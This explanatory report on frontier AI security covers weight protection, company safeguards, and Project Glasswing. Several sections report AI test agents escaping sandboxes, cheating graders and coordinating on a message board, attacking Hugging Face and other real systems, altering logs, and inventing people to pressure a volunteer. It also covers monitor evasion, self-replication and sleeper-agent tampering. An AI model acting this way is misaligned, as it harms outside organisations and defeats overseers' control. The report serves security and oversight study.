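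If someone invented the sealed devices RAND imagined, a company could put its most capable model in them. It could also keep that model for internal use and sell access to weaker ones. The 2026 standard takes the second approach and allows no public access to anything on its network. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies close to automating AI research to earn more and more from using their best models internally. A company that still depended on selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or accept a lower level of security.

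The cap could also restrict internal use, since thousands of AI researchers working inside an enclave would produce a lot of text. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, sending out summaries, or having the model write only a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

### Missing hardware and unsuitable standards

Today's AI chips do not meet the 2026 standard. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a protected area in a separate general-purpose processor to keep their memory private. The standard requires the AI chip to control this itself. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, although a state might well bribe a technician to tamper with a machine.

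Checking each piece of code separately is not enough either. Multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers is a normal step in running a model. If an attacker can request that step alone, using a list with a 1 in one position and 0s everywhere else, the result is a column of the weights. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole table. The draft describes two possible solutions. The chip could refuse to run operations outside an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or the company could merge the steps into larger programs and verify that they never leak data. Nobody has shown that either would be practical for all the ways companies use their models, and the draft calls it uncertain whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

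Existing rules for data centres do not fill these gaps. The American think tank behind Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found many of their requirements useful, but concluded that their writers had not designed them for AI training. It identified several problems:

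- Standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, while most traffic in AI training passes between chips inside it, too fast for ordinary monitoring tools.
- Training software regularly saves the weights so that it can restart after a fault. Each saved file is a portable copy of the model, but the standards do not protect these files adequately.
- Small controllers that manage each server can give an intruder a way to spread through a whole cluster.
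- Only a few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
- Outside classified facilities, standards rarely require enough protection against leaking radio signals.

The think tank recommends adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards such as NIST's catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues did this a month later, but their draft leaves much of the detail to each company.

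### The cost in money and lost work

Neither RAND nor the 2026 standard estimates what SL5 would cost. Ladish guessed in 2024 that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. RAND does give staffing figures, but the salaries of 100 security specialists would be small beside the cost of a frontier model. The larger expenses are probably special buildings, custom hardware and slower work.

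Many of the measures described above could slow down work. Researchers would have to wait for approval of their code and give up familiar tools, including some used in safety research. A security alarm could also stop a training run, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of the lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to shut a system down. Nobody has measured how much these measures would slow a company.

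RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity. Some considered output limits extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Some of this disagreement may come from experts having different uses in mind. A strict limit might hardly affect a team studying a model in one building, but it would shut down a popular chatbot.

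### Would any company accept this?

Some security practitioners object that SL5 is unrealistic because no company would accept so much isolation. In their experience, organisations ask for the highest level of protection, refuse the measures it requires, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's own benchmark already contains one such compromise. It requires a "completely isolated network" but permits external connections to it for critical production uses.

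Thiergart accepts much of this criticism. She said in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Official clearances take too long, many essential engineers are not American citizens, and few of them would move to a data centre in the desert. She proposed using government methods where they fit, adapting them where possible, and inventing new ones for the rest.

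Under the 2026 draft, engineers could stay in San Francisco and connect from a shielded office. They could experiment freely outside the weight enclaves, and private vetting would replace government clearances. The contributors acknowledged in the draft include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the idea seriously, although the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

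Each of these concessions makes SL5 easier to accept but weakens its protection. An office in San Francisco needs a long-distance link, and Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryptors in a row could protect that link from a state. They also doubt that private vetting is enough. A design that falls short of SL5 could still be worth having if it made theft slower and more expensive, which Thiergart considers achievable.

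The practitioners' worry about weak substitutes is harder to answer. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify its shielded rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. Without an outside inspector, a company under commercial pressure could relax the rules and still say it meets SL5.

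## How well protected are the leading AI companies now?

Security reviews reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026 found that OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out criminals but not a determined state. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels.

RAND seems to have done the reviews. Anthropic objected to how the assessments had been described and said that RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems, Faisal reports. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not verify the story. Reviewers without inside access might miss serious flaws as easily as good protections, so Anthropic's objection is a reason to doubt the exact grade but not a reason to assume the true grade is higher.

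Two former officials supported the warning. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' security and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies need isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers, and fewer employees with access to sensitive information. Rosen also wants the American government to share classified threat assessments with them.

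In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. If he and the reviewers are both roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic have improved by less than one level in almost three years. Their models became far more useful to a thief over the same period.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic agrees that it could not stop the most capable attackers. It protects its strongest models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is not the same as RAND's SL3. A security blogger summarises the company's risk report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days in one attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers, though it can't inspect its rivals'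 systems.

This fits a grade of "just below SL3" quite well. RAND defines SL3 partly by the ability to stop insiders, so a company whose protections don't cover the insiders with the most access does not meet the definition, even if it resists criminals well.

The August report lists ten protections for model weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave, a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hardware keys for logging in. RAND expects hardware keys at SL2 and strict limits on output at SL3. However, Anthropic has blacked out the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so a reader can't tell how complete any of them is. An earlier plan, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes in its history of the policy, included fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them.

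Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. Attackers benefit from better AI faster than defenders improve. And as the company makes distillation and anonymous use harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

A company's security also depends on the data centres that house its chips. In 2025 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, co-wrote a report on the physical weaknesses of these sites. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report warned that fairly cheap attacks could disable today's leading sites for months, and that intruders could steal or spy on the models inside. It judged that even sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable. Harris feared that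 owners might be unable to upgrade dozens of sites later.

The companies are putting more effort into counter-espionage. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The head of Strider, an intelligence company, said that foreign spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries. Experienced staff should help counter recruitment attempts by spies and threats from insiders, which ordinary security teams know less about, but they can't quickly change where the weights are stored or how the chips work.

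### Break-ins that became public

In April 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, the company's executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had obtained no information about customers or partners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there, later called it a "major security incident". Unnamed colleagues played it down, saying that the hacker had reached only the forum. The breach was much less serious than a theft of model weights, but researchers discuss their work on such a forum, so the hacker could have found algorithmic insights there without obtaining any customer information.

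Three years later, outsiders used one of Anthropic's most capable models without permission. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* appears to describe the same incident, and dates the first unauthorised use to the day the limited release began.

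Anthropic blocked the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned about it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was reachable without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The contractors never got the weights, so closing the route ended their access.

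In July 2026, the small security firm Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI and took over employee accounts. The intrusion was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that the company can repair them. It became widely known in September through reports such as *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

The result is still awkward for OpenAI, because a small firm with a commercially available AI model is well within the range of attackers SL3 is supposed to stop. But RAND's scale is about protecting model weights, and an employee's account might give access to email and documents but not to the machines that store the weights. The intrusion is good evidence that OpenAI's ordinary office systems were poorly protected, but weaker evidence that someone could have stolen a model.

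None of these intruders needed the exotic methods that RAND associates with states. A state could get in the same way and would be less likely to report what it found.

### What the companies promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company would then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. All twelve include protecting model weights. Beyond what the law requires, nobody outside a company can make it follow its framework, and the company can rewrite the framework.

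Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, adopted in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table shows the policy's security measures.

| Trigger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
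| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| A model can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Research into unusually strong security, and AI analysis of records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic writes that it cannot follow the recommendations in the last column "unilaterally". Its goals for improving security are public targets rather than "hard commitments". Even SL4 might not be enough for a model that automates AI research, because a state might well use one of its few top-priority operations to steal it.

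Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause. Anthropic also said its next standard, ASL-4, would protect model weights from theft by states, although it had not yet worked out the details.

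Anthropic first weakened its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as those with lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or with the right to request temporary access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, in the same month.

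Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. But a single employee could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the weights online.

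*AI companies aren't planning to secure* also objects that a company vulnerable to its insiders is vulnerable to the many attackers who can hack into an insider's computer or accounts. The article presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove it.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved protection against state attackers into its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defending the rewrite in a personal capacity adds that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

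Anthropic's argument applies better to pausing than to security. If several companies hold equally capable models, a thief can rob the one with the weakest defences, so one company's effort achieves little. But if one company is ahead, its model is the one worth stealing, and its security matters a great deal whatever the others do. Anthropic partly accepts this. It still promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise holds only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so it would never apply in a close race.

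Google DeepMind's framework also links security to capability and, like Anthropic's recommendations, stops at level 4 even for a model that automates AI research. A different weakness of OpenAI's framework is that the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a company-by-company assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The institute wants OpenAI to give up that power and make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside.

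METR's twelve frameworks include one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which makes promises to guard those weights largely irrelevant. They may be becoming less open with models that are good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. This decision limits who can use the model, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to any level of protection against theft of the weights.

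### Models that nobody outside can use

A company's best model is often one it has not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal system called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rival can't distil an unreleased model by paying for its answers, so to get its abilities the rival would have to steal the weights, recruit an insider or break into the company's network.

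Unreleased models may also have weaker safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that internal tools can be less restricted than those it sells, and employees often start using a model before the company has finished testing it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely.

An attacker might prefer to tamper with an internal model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed evaluations and misbehaved later. It suggests that China could target AI meant for American infrastructure or defence in this way. Tampering could have wider effects if the company uses the model to help train or test the next one. The article also cites the security company CrowdStrike's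 finding that China-related hacking rose by 150% in 2024, though this figure covers hacking in general rather than attacks on AI companies in particular.

Intruders might also try to steal a model's discoveries. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and communications. Someone who stole a description of such a discovery could use it without the model or many chips.

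These facts show that unreleased models are especially valuable, but they are not necessarily the easiest to steal. Released models have to answer queries from the public and run on many machines, often in several companies' data centres. Unreleased models can run in fewer places and need no public connection, but a company loses this advantage if it handles both in the same way.

Under differential security, a company would apply its strictest protection to a few especially dangerous models instead of protecting everything equally. It might keep them in one isolated building, admit only a few named researchers, and check all code that runs beside the weights, while serving customers from ordinary data centres. The SL5 Task Force's weight enclaves work on this principle. Differential security would cost much less than moving the whole company to SL5 and would not disrupt sales. It would mainly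 burden the company's own researchers, who are also best placed to demand exceptions.

Differential security works only if the protected model is different from those outside the protection. According to the August commentary, Claude Fable 5, which anyone can pay to use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available by invitation, but has broader filters around it. The filters affect customers, but a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. To benefit from stricter protection, Anthropic would have to keep a model like Model 2 separate and sell a weaker one.

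### What outsiders cannot check

Some secrecy about security is reasonable, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic therefore redacts parts of its risk reports, and its policy provides for outside experts with no financial interest in the company to read the full text and publish their opinion of it. But the policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are significant. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other senior employee decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately, and the public has to trust their judgment.

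In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, not whether a spy could steal the weights. Still, closer inspection is possible, since four competitors let the same outsider examine some of their most sensitive systems.

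Elected officials have had less success. After Claude models gained access to real computers during tests in 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for details. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

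AI companies are sometimes unaware of gaps in their own protections. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not block requests from the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people, whom only the contracting companies had vetted, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. In February 2026, before it found the fault, Anthropic published a report rating the risk as very low, a mistake that outside readers could not have spotted. It has since corrected the rating to low.

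The theft of a model would be even harder to notice, because copying it leaves the original in place, and a state that stole one for hacking or weapons research would have strong reason to keep it secret. Yet Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one AI company was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China.

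## What keeps an AI system from breaking out by itself?

An AI agent working inside the company that built it is like a human insider, since it is already past the outer defences and often holds passwords or other credentials. Unlike an employee, it can run as thousands of copies that work day and night. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. It published the list on 31 August, seven weeks after models being tested at OpenAI broke out and attacked another company.

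### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend. The company had noticed them through monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real alarms from false ones, but it did not know whose agents they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

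OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got online through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that many tests shared, then looked for ways to cheat. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

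Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Agents also attacked OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of it. An alert about that activity, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended, started the investigation that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

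OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar behaviour in ExploitGym, but they decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took eight weeks from their first unauthorised internet access to understand what was happening.

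### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each run the model was looking for a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

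Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity.

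The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped. Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness, an explanation that better fits Opus 4.7's behaviour.

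The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. No agent escaped its test environment, since AISI had allowed the connection, but the incident shows that an agent with permitted access can still attack strangers.

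According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September, agents escaped again despite the improvements OpenAI had made since July, and the company paused training for a second time, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The day before, Fortune had reported that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, so the company's August statement that the July events did not affect customer data may have been incomplete.

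### Copying weights

An agent that leaves its test environment still runs on its developer's chips, where the developer can stop it, unless it also copies its weights to other computers. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy its weights in any of its three incidents. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face describes agents taking credentials, code and test data, not model weights.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, when told to, could break into a second computer, copy a set of weights there and get the copy to answer questions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate trial, one instruction started a chain in which the model spread from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and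 India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But the Claude models were copying Qwen's weights, which the researchers had made accessible to them. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would have had to break into the secured servers that hold its own weights and get a file past the limits on outbound data. The researchers also supplied suitable chips and made each target easy to break into, with one known kind of flaw and no other defences. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

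The results therefore show that AI agents are quickly getting better at installing a copy of a model on a poorly defended machine, but not that they can steal a guarded model. In some runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across.

### Surviving elsewhere

A copy on someone else's computer lasts only until the owner notices it. AISI's 2025 set of tests, RepliBench, separates copying weights from the other skills an escaped system would need, such as opening a cloud account, passing an identity check and staying in place. Mythos 5 met a small obstacle of this kind in one of Anthropic's incidents, when it needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and failed, but then found a free email provider that did not require one.

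METR studied a related danger, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, possibly on the developer's own machines. It concluded that agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It expected this to change as models improved.

The July events partly support both parts of this judgment. Agents created 22 administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems, and agents running on a different model later regained access using material earlier agents had left behind. But OpenAI removed those accounts in the first hours of 20 July, and the agents depended on its chips to run. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who think an agent's persistence, objectives and access matter far more than whether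 it can copy itself.

### Cheating or hostility?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained that way, so many joined the attack to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

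Greenblatt reports that agents often tried to fool the scoring program but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part in the hacking, and one called it "clearly unethical". Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". AISI's case is more troubling on this point because the agent tried to deceive people without being told to, while still working on its assigned task.

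None of this is evidence that the models wanted to harm people or keep running after their tests ended. The closest OpenAI's account comes to such evidence is that some agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. An AI system with lasting aims of its own could do the same, and would have much more reason to hide it. So the way companies caught these agents is a poor guide to whether they would catch one that was hiding its actions.

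### Measures against the AI and against thieves

Most of the measures that contain an AI agent are ordinary security measures, and several also make theft by people harder.

| Measure | Effect on an AI agent | Effect on a human thief |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | Confine the code it runs | Little, unless the thief is working through an agent |
| Minimal credentials | Leave it few systems to enter | Strong, since a bribed employee or stolen account opens less |
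| Limits on outbound traffic | Cut it off from outside computers | Strong, since weights are harder to copy out |
| Logs that the system cannot change | Preserve evidence of what it did | Useful, especially against insiders |
| Means of shutdown | Stop it on the company's machines | Weak, since nobody can recall a stolen copy |

An isolated environment is only as secure as the services it can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but the internal service that supplied them with software did. OpenAI now surrounds risky tests with two separate layers of network controls, so that one flaw should not be enough to let an agent out. Anthropic asks outside testers to check the isolation before every test, and to have the model try to get out under close supervision. It also wants them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to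 look for other routes.

Many of OpenAI's test runs had shared a single credential, which the company withdrew in July. Anthropic had begun tightening its security in April, partly by reducing the number of people and programs with permanent access to machines that hold model weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

A cap on outbound data low enough to make copying two terabytes of weights take years would not stop an agent from sending a short command to another company's server. Containing an agent therefore requires controlling where data goes as well as how much leaves. OpenAI is restricting its research machines to a short list of approved destinations.

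Agents in the July attack altered some records of their actions, but METR and Redwood Research saw no successful change to the original transcripts. Those transcripts provide much of the evidence about what happened, but they didn't help prevent the attack because nobody read them in time. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack. This kind of monitoring also relies on models reasoning openly, and Anthropic admits that it accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which could teach them to disguise it.

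When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take about 150 actions in that time. Anthropic's new monitor is meant to block a suspicious action before it happens, then end the task. Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use on 29 July.

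Developers can also try to make a model less inclined to break out. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the ExploitGym test more than a hundredfold. It had left those protections off in July because the test was meant to measure what the model could do without them.

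## Can the world's other computer systems be hardened in time?

Hardening a computer system means making it more difficult to attack. The Five Eyes agencies and the signatories of the August 2026 letter want this for organisations such as banks, hospitals and water plants, and the same work could limit what a stolen or runaway model can do. AI has made it much faster to find flaws in software, but people still have to fix them and install the fixes, which can take months or never happen.

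### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had equally capable models. It committed $100 million in usage credits to the project and in June added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

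Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported in March 22 flaws from two weeks of work with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

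Outsiders can't check most of these results, because partners can repair their own products without announcing who found the flaw. The public evidence is mainly about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

A model first searches a program's code for flaws that an attacker could use. It may then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic passes some findings to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. Users then have to install it.

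Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for most of these stages.

| Stage | Flaws in open-source software, to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in a new release | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

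Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. At their average pace since April, about 90 patches a month, maintainers would need roughly four years to patch the remaining 4,458. That estimate is crude because many of the reports were recent. Of the reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without independent review, so some of those may describe flaws that don't exist.

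Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the totals differ because VulnCheck counted the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never answered its reports. Nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries first appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers probably had less than two months to act.

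The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic partly addresses these concerns in the ledger by publishing a hash (a short code calculated from the details) for each undisclosed flaw. Anyone can later use the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the details, but it can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

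VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rated six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% real flaws covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

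More careful checking might get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, which found 120 flaws in 15 projects. His team checks every finding and gives the maintainers evidence they can reproduce, and maintainers have patched 80% of the flaws. The sample is small, and he reports the results himself. Checking this carefully would also limit how many flaws Anthropic could report.

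Companies can patch their own code faster than the many open-source projects that rely on volunteers, because they have paid staff who can change it directly. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own programs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. AI can also write the patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for this, but a person must approve every patch that Claude Security suggests.

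### Getting patches installed

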